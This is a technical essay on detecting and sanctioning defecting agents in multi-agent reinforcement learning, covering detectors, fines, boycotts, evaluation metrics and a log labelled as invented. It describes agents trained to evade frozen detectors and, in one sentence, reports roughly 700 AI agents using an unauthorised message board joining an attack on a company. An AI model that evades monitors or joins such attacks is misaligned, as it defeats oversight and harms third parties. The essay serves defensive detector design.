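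The tests with adaptive agents also favour the detectors that trained on all ten agents, because the tests use new episodes from those same agents. Tian and Rizoiu therefore froze four detectors and, for each one, trained new agents for 100 iterations to avoid detection. The highest miss rate across the three starting policies was 23% for the easy-to-hard detector, 37% for the random-order one, 64% for the one co-trained with detector-trained agents, and 81% for the static one. This is better evidence that mixed training helps, though agents trained for longer might evade detection more often.

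Co-training also made the detector less dependent on recent labels. With training data through 2019 and test campaigns from 2021, the static detector had an F1 of 0.55 and the easy-to-hard detector had 0.79. Adding training data from 2020 raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.86.

Even with the easy-to-hard detector's error rates, only about 15% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 2%.

### When one opponent is enough

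*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) describes a game where the choice of training opponents mattered much less. Six agents share a resource for 100 steps, and on each step every agent either claims one unit or yields. An agent that claims alone gets the whole unit. If several claim it, a fraction *c* is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent with the least so far. A defector can take everything if the others always yield, but contesting every unit wastes a lot of the resource when there are no defectors.

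The cooperators share a policy and have no separate detector. The policy reads public information, including how much each agent has collected and how often it has claimed. From this, it has to infer how many defectors there are, between zero and two, and decide when to contest their claims. Training aims to raise the cooperators' average total and make their totals more equal.

Savcı compared three sets of opponents that learn to maximise their own share: a single defector, a population of four, and a league. In the league, the cooperators trained against all the defectors from earlier rounds, and each round added a new one that had learned to exploit the latest cooperators. Savcı then trained another defector against each finished policy and scored it by dividing its share of the resource by an equal share. A score of 1 is fair, and 6 means the defector took everything.

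With *c* at 0.3, all three methods averaged about 1.48, so the defector took about 25% of the resource instead of 17%. With *c* at 0.5, the averages ranged from 1.18 to 1.46, and the differences were within the uncertainty of five runs per method. Policies trained only against a defector that always claims scored 1.90 and 2.03. Savcı therefore agrees with Tian and Rizoiu that learning opponents make better training partners than fixed ones.

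Five runs could easily miss a moderate difference, so these results do not show that the three methods are equally good. The comparison also leaves out the two higher levels of waste. Elsewhere in the paper, Savcı writes that training with a single defector gives inconsistent results when waste is low and that a league is needed. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison.

One opponent may have been enough because the game is simple. A defector has only two actions and can vary little except when and how often it claims, so one learning defector may cover most of the possibilities. The propaganda accounts, by contrast, choose among many combinations of emotion, post type and timing, and their starting policies lead them to different strategies.

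The tests also measure different things. Tian and Rizoiu test whether a detector recognises kinds of agents it did not train with, a test on which specialised training does badly. Savcı measures how much a new defector can take from the group, so a policy can score well without correctly identifying the defector, as long as defecting gives the defector no advantage.

A low score on this test doesn't rule out a weakness in the cooperators. When waste was highest, with *c* at 0.9, a trained defector scored 1.20 against league-trained cooperators, but one that always claimed scored 3.93. The trained defector had learned to hold back because the cooperators would contest its claims. The defector that always claimed kept claiming when contested, and contesting it earned the cooperators almost nothing. The pool of training opponents should therefore include some defectors that never adapt.

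The same policy also worked poorly in large groups. When Savcı put it in a group of 48 agents with one defector, the cooperators barely contested for about 30 steps, because the policy averages its evidence over all the agents and one defector hardly changes the average. Adding a signal based on the most suspicious agent, together with information about who had just claimed, reduced the defector's score from 20.2 to 6.9. A detector that judges each agent separately would avoid this dilution.

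### Opponents that pursue reward

Six of the ten games in Tian and Rizoiu's study explicitly reward the simulated accounts for avoiding detection, so that the detector can train against a determined adversary. Agents in a social dilemma have different incentives. In the apple game, they pursue apples, and although they may learn to avoid flags, they do so only as a by-product of avoiding the sanctions that follow.

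In the harvest example, suppose an agent loses 2 apples per 100 steps for each flag. A defector that harvests 5 keeps about 3.1 on average, while an agent that harvests 2 keeps about 1.9. An agent that pursues reward would therefore continue to defect openly. An agent rewarded only for avoiding flags would harvest as little as possible, so it would comply and no longer serve as an example of defection. The propaganda games don't lose their examples this way, because a simulated campaign account keeps its label however it behaves.

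Pursuing reward can make agents easier to catch. When Tian and Rizoiu rewarded agents only for engagement, a frozen detector's performance against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92, because the agents learned the rapid, emotional retweeting typical of the archived campaigns. The effect depended on the starting policy. Agents that had already trained for engagement did not become easier to catch by the study's measure of survival.

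A designer should therefore train defectors on apples minus expected fines to learn how they will probably behave, and use agents explicitly rewarded for avoiding flags to learn how much worse the outcome could be. A detector trained only against agents rewarded for avoiding flags might become very good at catching subtle defectors that rarely appear, and flag more honest agents as a result.

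## Turning flags into sanctions

A detector changes agents' behaviour only through the consequences of being flagged. If flagged agents are fined, a defector has reason to comply once complying earns it more than defecting. Both kinds of detector error weaken this incentive, because a missed defector keeps its gain and a false alarm fines an agent that complied.

### When a fine deters

Suppose defecting earns an agent *g* more than complying, and every flagged agent loses *s*. Let *d* be the detection rate (1 minus the miss rate) and *f* the false-alarm rate. A defector gains *g* and expects to lose *d* · *s*, while a compliant agent expects to lose *f* · *s*. Complying is the better choice when *g* − *d* · *s* < −*f* · *s*, which rearranges to

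g < s · (d − f)

Deterrence depends on the gap between the rate at which a detector flags defectors and the rate at which it flags compliant agents. A detector that flags 95% of defectors and 45% of compliant agents deters no better than one that flags 50% of defectors and no compliant agents.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) derives the same condition for crime and credits the economist Png with showing in 1986 that the two errors weaken deterrence equally. This holds for people who care only about their average outcome. For people who dislike risk, false convictions weaken deterrence more, because someone punished without having stolen anything is poorer than a thief and feels the loss more. False convictions also had the larger effect in laboratory experiments where people could steal from each other, and differences in expected utility fully explained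 this. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the equal-effect assumption suits learning agents better.

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, tested the condition in a game where people chose how much money to contribute to a shared pot. A fine took 60% or 80% of whatever a player kept back, and only the 80% fine made contributing more profitable than keeping the money. Missing a quarter of free riders reduced the 80% fine's expected value to 60%, and mistakenly fining a quarter of full contributors reduced the incentive to contribute by the same amount. Both errors lowered contributions by similar amounts. They also lowered contributions under the 60% fine, which was already too small, and the condition does not predict this.

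The table applies the condition to the harvest example. The gain is the difference between the two groups' average harvests, in apples per 100 steps.

| Situation | Gain from defecting | d − f | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| At training time | 3 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| Both means rise by 1, old threshold | 3 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| Both means rise by 1, new threshold | 3 | 0.87 | 3.5 |
| The means close in on each other | 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 |

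In the second row, the detector catches 99.4% of defectors, more than it did at training time. But the fine has to be about a quarter larger, because the detector now flags so many compliant agents that complying no longer saves an agent much in fines.

Here *d* is the chance that a defector is actually punished, so a rule that skips some punishments, such as Tang and colleagues' adaptive punishment probability, lowers *d*. The condition matters less for expulsion, because an expelled agent can't defect again whatever its incentives. In the chess games, expulsion worked better than showing the agents suspicion scores.

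### The base rate becomes an outcome

Agents usually differ in how much they gain by defecting, so a given fine deters some of them and not others. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model this for a classifier whose targets respond to it. A person complies if the cost of complying is at most

r · (TPR − FPR)

where *r* is how much better a favourable decision is than an unfavourable one, TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, and FPR is the chance for someone who doesn't. For a detector, the term in brackets equals *d* − *f*. The compliance rate is then the share of people whose cost falls below this value.

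Suppose the gains from defecting are spread evenly between 0 and 4 apples, and the fine is 3.46. With the detector as trained, the fine deters every agent that gains less than 3, so 75% comply. If compliers and defectors both then harvest more and the designer keeps the old threshold, the detector's errors weaken the fine, which now deters only agents that gain less than about 2.4. Compliance falls to 59%, so the base rate of defection that the detector faces rises from 25% to 41%.

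The threshold that deters best can therefore differ from the most accurate one. In the harvest example, *d* − *f* is largest at a threshold of 3.5 whatever the base rate. At 4.8, the most accurate threshold for a 2% base rate, the gap drops to 0.58 and the fine has to rise to 5.2.

A threshold of 2.2 gives the same gap of 0.58, but it flags 42% of compliant agents and misses almost no defectors. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) uses this symmetry in a proof. When the distributions are symmetric, a designer can swap the two error rates without changing the disincentive to offend. Since both thresholds deter defection equally, the designer can choose between them by comparing the harm to compliant agents.

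On that measure, a high threshold with a large fine looks attractive. At a threshold of 3.5, with the smallest fine that deters, each compliant agent loses about 0.23 apples per 100 steps to mistaken fines. At 4.8 it loses about 0.013, even though the fine is larger.

However, the condition must hold for every form of defection an agent could learn. With the threshold at 4.8 and the fine at 5.2, a defector that cuts its harvest from 5 to 3.6 is flagged only about 12% of the time and ends up about 1 apple ahead of a compliant agent. Deterring it would take a fine of about 14. With the threshold and fine both at 3.5, a defector does best by harvesting about 2.7, which puts it only 0.2 ahead. A high threshold flags fewer honest agents but leaves more room for moderate defection, which learning agents are likely to find.

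### Better detection or a larger fine

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies how much an institution should check and how heavily it should punish. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 units worse off than being accepted. The applicant fakes the statement as long as 0.2 + 2*p* < 0.6, where *p* is the chance of detection, so a 20% detection rate is enough to stop it.

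Checking beyond that point deters nobody else. In a version of the model where checks also flag honest applicants at a rate proportional to *p*, accuracy peaks at exactly the level of checking that deters faking, provided that this level gives higher accuracy than no checking. Further checks only harm honest applicants, who stop applying if the rate is high enough. Agents in the apple game can't withdraw, so false alarms would push them toward defecting instead.

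Behaviour in this model depends only on the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so halving one and doubling the other deters equally well. But the two differ in cost. Detection uses resources, while a harsher penalty does disproportionate harm to the wrongly accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that ignores this harm will choose the harshest penalty allowed and very little detection. If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty for society is

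Δ* = √[2(qα + c) / (κqα)]

where *q* is the share of honest applicants, α is the false-alarm rate as a fraction of the detection rate, *c* is the cost of detection and κ is the weight given to the harm. The gain from cheating does not appear in the formula. If cheating becomes more tempting, the institution should therefore detect more of it and leave the penalty alone.

This advice assumes that false alarms rise only in proportion to detection. But in the harvest example, lowering the threshold from 4.8 to 3.5 multiplies detection by 1.6 and false alarms by about 26. Better features or longer observation would avoid this disproportionate rise.

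### A boycott instead of a fine

Fines require someone with the power to collect them. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested a sanction that compliant agents can impose by themselves, which is to boycott the agents that a detector flags. Each compliant agent *i* trains on a changed reward:

R′_i = R_i − B · (average reward of the flagged agents)

R_i is the agent's own reward and *B* is the boycotting ratio. When *B* is 1 and one agent is flagged, a compliant agent values taking an apple out of that agent's reach as much as picking one itself. The method assumes agents can see how much the others collect.

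Both main games had five agents on a 20 × 20 grid with apple trees, and four of the five always complied. In the first game, a tree died if agents took more than five apples from it. The rule was to collect no more than three at a time, but the defector took up to five. A simple rule-based detector identified it with 100% accuracy, so this game tests only the boycott.

In the second game, one agent was stronger and could collect five apples in one step, while the others needed two steps. The rule required every agent to train on a reward that turned negative once the agent had collected more than two units of reward over the previous three steps. The rule was meant to stop the strong agent from taking everything, but that agent ignored it. Nobody can observe another agent's training reward, so Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise its effects.

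The researchers collected 10,000 trajectories from trained agents, half from agents that followed the rule and half from agents that did not. They reduced each trajectory to its sequence of rewards, set aside 20% for testing, and trained a four-layer neural network on the rest. The network classified the test trajectories with high accuracy, especially the longer ones. The paper doesn't specify whether the compliant examples came from strong or weak agents. If many came from weak ones, the network may have partly learned to tell strong agents from weak ones.

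The agents trained for 30,000 episodes at each boycotting ratio. The table shows the average number of apples per agent over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. When every agent complied, each collected 984.7 apples in the first game. In the second, the weak agents collected 796.2 each and the strong one 887.2.

| Boycotting ratio | First game, compliant | First game, defector | Second game, compliant | Second game, defector |
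|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1063.3 | 795.5 | 1110.0 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1013.9 | 791.2 | 1045.0 |
| 1.0 | 949.5 | 891.7 | 777.8 | 969.0 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 | 762.2 | 869.6 |
| 2.0 | 909.9 | 818.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 |

Without a boycott, defecting was more rewarding than complying in both games. In the first game, this reversed at a ratio of 1.0, where the defector collected 891.7 but could have collected 984.7 by complying. In the second game, it reversed at a ratio of 1.5.

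Neither detector learned online. The classifier in the second game can go out of date, unlike the rule in the first, and Sun and colleagues tested it only on other trajectories from the same collection. At a ratio of 1.5, the boycotted defector collected 869.6 apples, slightly fewer than an honest strong agent would have. A classifier that relied mainly on reward size could stop flagging the defector because the boycott was working.

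### How accurate the detector has to be

Sun and colleagues leave open how detection errors would affect the boycott. Their tables allow a rough calculation that is not in their paper. It assumes that an agent's losses are proportional to its chance of being flagged, and that a wrongly flagged agent loses as much as a defector.

In the first game, defecting without a boycott gains 1063.3 − 984.7 = 78.6 apples. A boycott at a ratio of 1.0 leaves the defector with 1063.3 − 891.7 = 171.6 fewer. Boycotts therefore deter defection only if *d* − *f* exceeds 78.6 / 171.6, or about 0.46. In the second game, defecting gains 222.8 and a boycott at a ratio of 1.5 takes away 240.4, so *d* − *f* must exceed about 0.93. Below these ratios, even a perfect detector would not deter defection.

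| Game and boycotting ratio | Defector's loss | Combined loss of the four compliant agents | d − f needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, 1.0 | 171.6 | 106.0 | 0.46 |
| First game, 1.5 | 191.6 | 109.6 | 0.41 |
| First game, 2.0 | 245.3 | 264.4 | 0.32 |
| Second game, 1.5 | 240.4 | 133.2 | 0.93 |
| Second game, 2.0 | 250.4 | 369.6 | 0.89 |

The requirement in the first game is easy to meet. In the second, a detector that caught 97% of defectors could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of compliant agents. The harvest detector's gap of 0.87 at training time would be large enough for the first game but not the second. Once the two groups' harvests become more similar, its gap falls to 0.38, which would be too small even for the first game at a ratio of 1.0 or 1.5 if the gains and losses stayed the same.

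These estimates are approximate. If the boycott in the second game relied on the classifier's output, the measured losses already reflect its misses, and the true requirement is somewhat lower. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so small differences between ratios may be noise.

A stronger boycott makes up for a weaker detector, but it also takes apples from compliant agents. In the second game, raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2.0 took another 10 apples from the defector and 236 from the four compliant agents together, and barely lowered the accuracy the detector needs. In the first game, raising the ratio from 1.0 to 1.5 took few apples from the compliant agents, but raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 took 155 from them and 54 from the defector.

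Sun and colleagues compare the boycotting ratio to a tax rate. A higher tax rate brings in more money but also leads more people to evade the tax. Similarly, a stronger boycott could lead some compliant agents to stop complying.

### Who pays for punishing

A lone defector did little harm to each of the others in these games. Each compliant agent lost 8.7 apples to the defection in the first game and 0.7 in the second. The weakest boycotts that deterred the defector took a further 26.5 and 33.3 apples from each compliant agent. If the defector gives in, the boycott ends and the agents recover this loss, but every agent would prefer the others to do the boycotting, which is called the second-order free-rider problem. Sun and colleagues avoid it by building the boycott into the compliant agents' reward, so these agents never choose whether to take part.

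Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, let agents make that choice. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and after each round they could punish another agent. Punishing cost the punisher 10 points and the target 3. A punisher whose target had defected received a reward, which Dasgupta and Musolesi set at two different levels:

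- With a reward of 7, punishing a defector cost the punisher 3 points overall. No population learned to punish, and all of them ended up defecting.
- With a reward of 12, punishing a defector earned the punisher 2 points overall. Every population learned to cooperate.

The smaller reward, which left agents at a loss when they punished defectors, failed to get them to punish even when punishing raised their public reputations and agents could choose partners by reputation.

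The defector's fine is only 3 points, so most of the larger reward of 12 has to come from another source. In Köster and colleagues' berry game, by contrast, the target's loss of 35 points would have covered the punisher's gain of 15.

The reward also depends on knowing who really defected, which the simulation determines without error. If agents had to rely on a detector's flags and were rewarded only when the target had defected, punishing a flagged agent would earn, on average, 12 times the share of flags that are correct, minus 10. This is positive only if more than five in six flags are correct. With the harvest detector's original error rates, that requires more than about 26% of agents to be defecting. Below that level, punishing flagged agents would bring a net loss, and agents would learn to stop unless the designer raised the threshold or the reward.

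Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, where agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, where uninvolved agents do it. Populations with both kinds cooperated the most and learned to do so fastest, but they had the lowest total reward because they had twice as many chances to punish someone unfairly. Populations with only direct punishment had the highest total reward, although about 10% of their agents kept defecting. Agents in these populations punished often and unfairly at first, but eventually punished only defectors.

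Those populations also punished less as cooperation spread, which reduced the pressure on the remaining defectors. Without partner selection, they went through small cycles in which defection rose, punishment followed, and defection fell again. The base rate of defection for a detector in such a group would keep changing even after the agents had mostly learned to cooperate.

### When agents defect together

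In all their experiments, Sun and colleagues assume that at least 80% of agents comply with the rule. They chose these agents at random and built the rule into them, so the agents could not switch to defecting. The paper does not establish how small this majority could be.

Sun and colleagues' third experiment gives some indication. It used the first game's rule with ten agents. Eight always complied, and the other two could each comply or defect. The researchers trained the agents separately for each combination, with and without a boycott at a ratio of 2. The table shows the two agents' average returns.

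| Choices of the two agents | Without a boycott | With a boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 728.1 each | 728.1 each |
| One defects, one complies | 935.0 for the defector, 677.4 for the other | 481.0 for the defector, 683.1 for the other |
| Both defect | 844.2 each | 677.8 each |

Without a boycott, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The boycott makes complying the better choice for each agent, and joint compliance becomes the only equilibrium.

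But the boycott is much weaker against two defectors. It lowers a lone defector's return by 454.0, but the return of each of a pair by only 166.4. One likely reason is that the boycott reward uses the average return of the flagged agents, so when two are flagged, taking an apple from either counts half as much. If one agent defects, the other gains only 5.3 by complying (683.1 instead of 677.8). By the same kind of calculation as before, a miss rate of just over 3% would erase this advantage and make joint defection an equilibrium again. Joint compliance would also remain an equilibrium, so the outcome would depend on where the agents started.

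The two agents also do better when both defect without a boycott (844.2) than when both comply (728.1). The harm must therefore fall on the other eight agents, whose returns the payoff table omits, or appear only later. The two agents share an interest in defecting, which a sanction designed for a lone defector does not address.

With more defectors, the sanction weakens for two reasons: fewer agents impose it, and they divide it among more targets. Suppose each compliant agent can take up to *L* from flagged agents in total, spread evenly among them. If a share *x* of agents defects and the flags are correct, each defector loses

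s = L · (1 − x) / x

This is 4*L* when 20% defect, *L* when half do, and *L*/4 when 80% do. If *L* equals the gain from defecting and *d* − *f* is 0.87, the sanction deters only while fewer than about 46% of agents defect. Below that level, defectors do better by complying, which strengthens the sanction on the rest. Above it, compliant agents do better by defecting, which weakens the sanction.

Defectors can be the majority in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents using an unauthorised message board joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, although tens of thousands of agents had been launched in total.

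A group of agents learning from scratch may also start above the tipping point, since none has yet learned to comply. A boycott would then be too weak when the group most needs it. Rewarding punishers works better, because punishing earns the most when there are many defectors, and even an agent that defects can earn the reward. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with direct punishment, most agents defected for roughly the first 350 episodes. Cooperation spread only after agents had learned that punishing defectors benefited them.

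## Testing a detector whose targets keep changing

Whether a sanction deters defection depends on the detector's current error rates. A test at the end of training measures only the rates at that moment, so while the agents keep learning, the designer has to keep measuring them and also test the detector on behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. Each of the tests below can reveal a failure the others miss.

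### Score each batch before training on it

The detector trains on new histories only after it has classified them and the designer has scored the results. Researchers who study data streams call this test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation. It reveals drift because every score comes from behaviour that the detector had not yet trained on.

A fixed test set can't reveal drift because it contains only the old behaviour. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) raises the same objection. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a separate test set works only if it matches the data at the time of the test, which requires synthetic data with known drift times. With simulated agents, a designer can meet this requirement by pausing learning after each round and running new episodes with the current policies.

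Averaging a detector's scores over the whole run would hide recent errors behind thousands of old correct verdicts, as *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* warns. If a detector judges 95% of its first 10,000 histories correctly but only 60% of the next 200, its running average falls only to 94.3%. A running average can also be too pessimistic because it includes the poor scores from the start of training, according to *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022). An average over recent histories avoids both problems.

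If labels arrive late, the designer can store the histories and score them in batches, which *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* calls interleaved chunks. The designer should score the detector's original verdict, even if an updated version would now give a different one, because the group acted on the original.

It also helps to save the numbers of defectors flagged and missed and of compliant agents flagged and cleared, as *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does for every test set. The paper recommends AUC when data shift, because measures that depend on a threshold don't distinguish a bad threshold from a bad model. Here AUC is the probability that a random defector looks more suspicious than a random compliant agent. In the harvest example, AUC is 0.98 at training time and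 stays there when both groups' harvests rise by 1, although false alarms increase from 6.7% to 30.9%. When the two groups' harvests move closer together, AUC falls to 0.76. A steady AUC therefore suggests that a new threshold will be enough, while a falling one suggests that the detector needs better features or more observations.

### Hold out whole strategies

If the designer splits episodes at random, the same defectors appear in both the training and test sets. A high score may then show only that the detector recognises defectors it was trained on.

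Tian and Rizoiu measured the size of this effect on archived propaganda accounts. Detectors trained and tested on accounts from the same state actor had an average F1 of 0.84 to 0.92. The average fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the test accounts came from a different actor. None of these accounts was adapting to the detectors, so the drop reflects how much the detectors relied on the habits of one group.

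Tian and Rizoiu also built a measure of the distance between two groups' behaviour, which needs no labels, to help choose which new groups to test first. A detector trained on one group tended to do worse on groups that were further away, but the rank correlation of −0.58 is too weak for the measure to replace testing.

The designer should report results for each strategy separately. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) looked for compromised agents among simulated traffic lights. Some of the compromised agents always showed the same phase, some received false readings, and some coordinated with each other. No single set of features worked best against every attack, and an average over the attacks would have hidden this.

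An unfamiliar strategy may also rely on one weakness that familiar ones rarely exploit. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which simulates attacks on computer networks, all the defenders did much worse against a new attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that this attacker used software vulnerabilities more than other routes, whereas the other attackers used the available routes about equally.

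### Cross-play and new opponents

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used cross-play to test whether agents that had learned to cooperate in separate runs could cooperate with each other. To apply cross-play to detectors, the designer scores every detector on every group of agents, in a table with a row for each group and a column for each detector. The pairs that trained together are on the diagonal. If their scores are much better than the rest, the detectors have specialised in their training partners, as Tian and Rizoiu's co-trained detectors did.

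Most researchers create the agents for cross-play by running the same program from different random starting points, or seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this is a fair substitute for using agents programmed by different people. They made 22 versions of one learning method, trained each with eight seeds, and discarded the 11 versions that played poorly. Pairs of agents from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85.

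Different seeds were therefore a good substitute in this case, but the study covered only one cooperative game and one method, and defectors may have learned by another. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) tests agents with partners from both the same training method and other methods, and a detector needs both tests too.

Pairing ten groups of agents with ten detectors gives 100 results, but these are weaker evidence than 100 independent results would be, because one weak detector affects ten of them. Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per version when they calculated their margins of error.

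All the agents in a cross-play table finished learning before the test, so none of them could look for the tested detector's weaknesses. To find them, the designer freezes the detector and trains new agents against it. Tian and Rizoiu did this and measured final miss rates of 0.18 to 0.23 for their best detector. If the miss rate is still rising when training stops, the final figure is too low. The designer should also count violations, because an agent that avoids flags by complying does not reveal a weakness in the detector.

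### Measure delay as well as errors

Even a detector that identifies every defector is useless if it does so after the patches are bare. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) defines detection delay as the time of detection minus the time of the change. For a detector of defectors, the change is the agent's first violation. The designer should also measure how long it takes to notice that the detector itself is outdated.

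An average delay can mislead if it leaves out the defectors that the detector never flags. Suppose one detector flags half of the defectors after 10 steps and never flags the others, so its average delay is 10 steps. A second detector flags the same half after 10 steps and the rest after 200, so its average is 105, although it is clearly better. It is safer to report the share of defectors flagged by each step.

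Error rates should also be reported with the period of time they cover. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of compliant agents in each 100-step stretch, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 9.6% of them at least once in a 1,000-step episode. *The MAL Simulator* shows how much small errors can matter. With perfect alerts, a trained defender had an average return of −6,501, compared with about −81,000 for doing nothing. When the alerts had false-positive and false-negative rates of 1% at each attack step, the defender's average return fell to −62,453, losing about three quarters of its advantage over doing nothing.

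### Include honest agents that look suspicious

Some detectors learn to flag incompetence, novelty or unusual success instead of defection. The designer should test for this with weak but honest agents, like the poor chess player that Le Mercier and colleagues put in the imposter's place, and with honest agents from several stages of learning. The designer should also calculate a separate false-alarm rate for each group, because the overall rate can hide a high rate in one of them. If a detector flags half of all honest beginners but only 5% of other honest agents, and beginners are a tenth of the honest agents, the overall false-alarm rate is only 9.5%.

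The test should also include unusually good agents. After the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had a long winning streak online, some people suspected him of cheating. According to *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026), the website Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating. The paper simulated 400 runs of 46 games, the length of his streak, by an honest player of similar strength and style. Its detector flagged none of them, but with only 400 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.75%.

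The designer should also test the detector on groups with no defectors. Murimi gave the detector the share of agents that were compromised, and it flagged that share of the group, starting with the most suspicious agents. This is a fair way to test a ranking, but it avoids the problem of choosing a threshold, which Murimi leaves to future work. If such a detector were set to flag ten of 100 agents and only two were defectors, at least eight of the flags would be wrong.

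### How success can make a detector look worse

Suppose a detector flags 90% of defectors and 10% of compliant agents. The table shows what happens among 1,000 agents at three base rates.

| Share of agents defecting | Defectors flagged | Compliant agents flagged | Share of flags that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 0.78 |
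| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 16% | 0.26 |

Precision falls when sanctions reduce defection, even though the detector hasn't changed, as in the harvest example. A designer who watches only precision might therefore replace a detector that is working well.

F1 on a balanced test set hides this, because the designer has fixed the base rate at 50%. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *p*,

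F1 = 2pd / [p + pd + (1 − p)f]

At *p* = 0.5, F1 becomes 2*d*/(1 + *d* + *f*), which depends only on the two error rates. Balanced F1 is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the detector has changed, but it doesn't show how many flags will be correct in use.

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in computer intrusion detection and called it the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that people still don't appreciate how low the false-alarm rate has to be. In this example, restoring precision to 69% at the 2% base rate would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, less than a tenth of the original.

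*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes a measure that accounts for the base rate. It is the fraction by which the flags reduce uncertainty about who is defecting. For this detector, it is 0.50 when 20% of agents defect and 0.34 when 2% do. Like precision, it changes with the base rate even if the detector stays the same, so the designer still needs to record *d*, *f* and *p* separately.

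### Trends that look like influence

Some detectors compare agents' behaviour over time, for instance to find agents that collude or retaliate. These detectors can give wrong results when they use data from the whole of training. When Papadopoulos and Psannis studied agents that had never met, their test's false positive rate was nearly 100%. Shuffling the data only within blocks of training time cut the rate to about 5%.

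The test measures how well one agent's actions predict another's next action over 12,000 rounds. It then shuffles the first agent's actions 200 times and repeats the measurement after each shuffle. If the original result is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports that the first agent influences the second. But shuffling over the whole run also removes any trend in the first agent's behaviour. If both agents change during training, their actions will therefore look more closely related than they do after shuffling, even if neither agent affects the other.

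Suppose agent A defects in 50% of rounds during the first half of training and in 2% during the second half. Agent B fires its beam at the same rates in each half, but regardless of what A does. Over the whole run, B fires in 48% of the rounds when A defects and in only 18% of the rounds when A complies, so B appears to punish defection. Shuffling A's actions across the whole run brings both figures to about 26%, which makes the original difference look significant. Shuffling them within each half leaves the figures at about 48% and 18%, so the original difference no longer looks significant.

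Papadopoulos and Psannis found the same problem in random sequences with no agents. The test reported influence in every pair when the probability of an action fell over time, but in only 5.8% of pairs when the probability was constant. Giving each learning agent its own exploration schedule didn't help. Keeping exploration constant reduced the false positive rate to 23.5%, so learning also created trends.

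A designer could discard the early part of training instead, but this wastes data and doesn't always work. When Papadopoulos and Psannis discarded the first two thirds, false positives fell to 3.05% in one game and 11.8% in the other.

Any detector that pools behaviour over training may have this problem. Sivachandran and Paleja's measure of retaliation, for example, compares a seller's actions after its rival defects with its actions after the rival cooperates. If both sellers' behaviour drifts, the measure could show retaliation where there is none. Before using such a detector, a designer should test it on pairs of agents from separate training runs, where any influence it detects must be a false alarm.

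The designer also needs to check that the corrected test can still find real influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis replaced 4% of one agent's actions with copies of the other's previous action. Shuffling within 32 blocks detected this link in 82.5% of pairs. Shuffling over the whole run gave a positive result in 100% of pairs, whether or not a link existed.

Shuffling within blocks requires behaviour to change little within each block. When the researchers made it change faster, false positives rose to 31.75%. The method can also miss influence that acts slowly. In one experiment where the influence followed a gradual trend, it found 43% of the real links, compared with 57.5% when the researchers discarded early training. Sanctions may change a policy gradually over many updates, so the method could miss their effect. Training the same group with and without sanctions would reveal that effect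 better.

### An invented test log

The following log is invented. It covers one detector over seven rounds of policy updates, with 10,000 agent histories in each round. The simulator provides the true labels, and the designer scores each round before any retraining. The last column is the detector's balanced accuracy measured against the other agents' sanctions instead of the true labels.

| Round | Agents defecting | Defectors flagged | Compliant agents flagged | Flags that are right | AUC | Agreement with sanctions |
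|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 0.97 | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% | 0.97 | 61% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 30% | 6% | 0.97 | 60% |
| 4 | 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% | 0.97 | 61% |
| 5 | 2% | 40% | 10% | 8% | 0.77 | 54% |
| 6 | 6% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 0.60 | 81% |
| 7 | 15% | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0.38 | 92% |

In round 2, the only change is a lower base rate of defection. Precision drops sharply, but the detector flags the same shares of defectors and compliant agents as before. Its agreement with sanctions also falls, because agents still sanction a few compliant agents by mistake, and these mistakes now outnumber the sanctions on defectors. Retraining wouldn't help, but the designer could raise the threshold or require a second flag before a sanction, after checking that the sanction would still deter defection.

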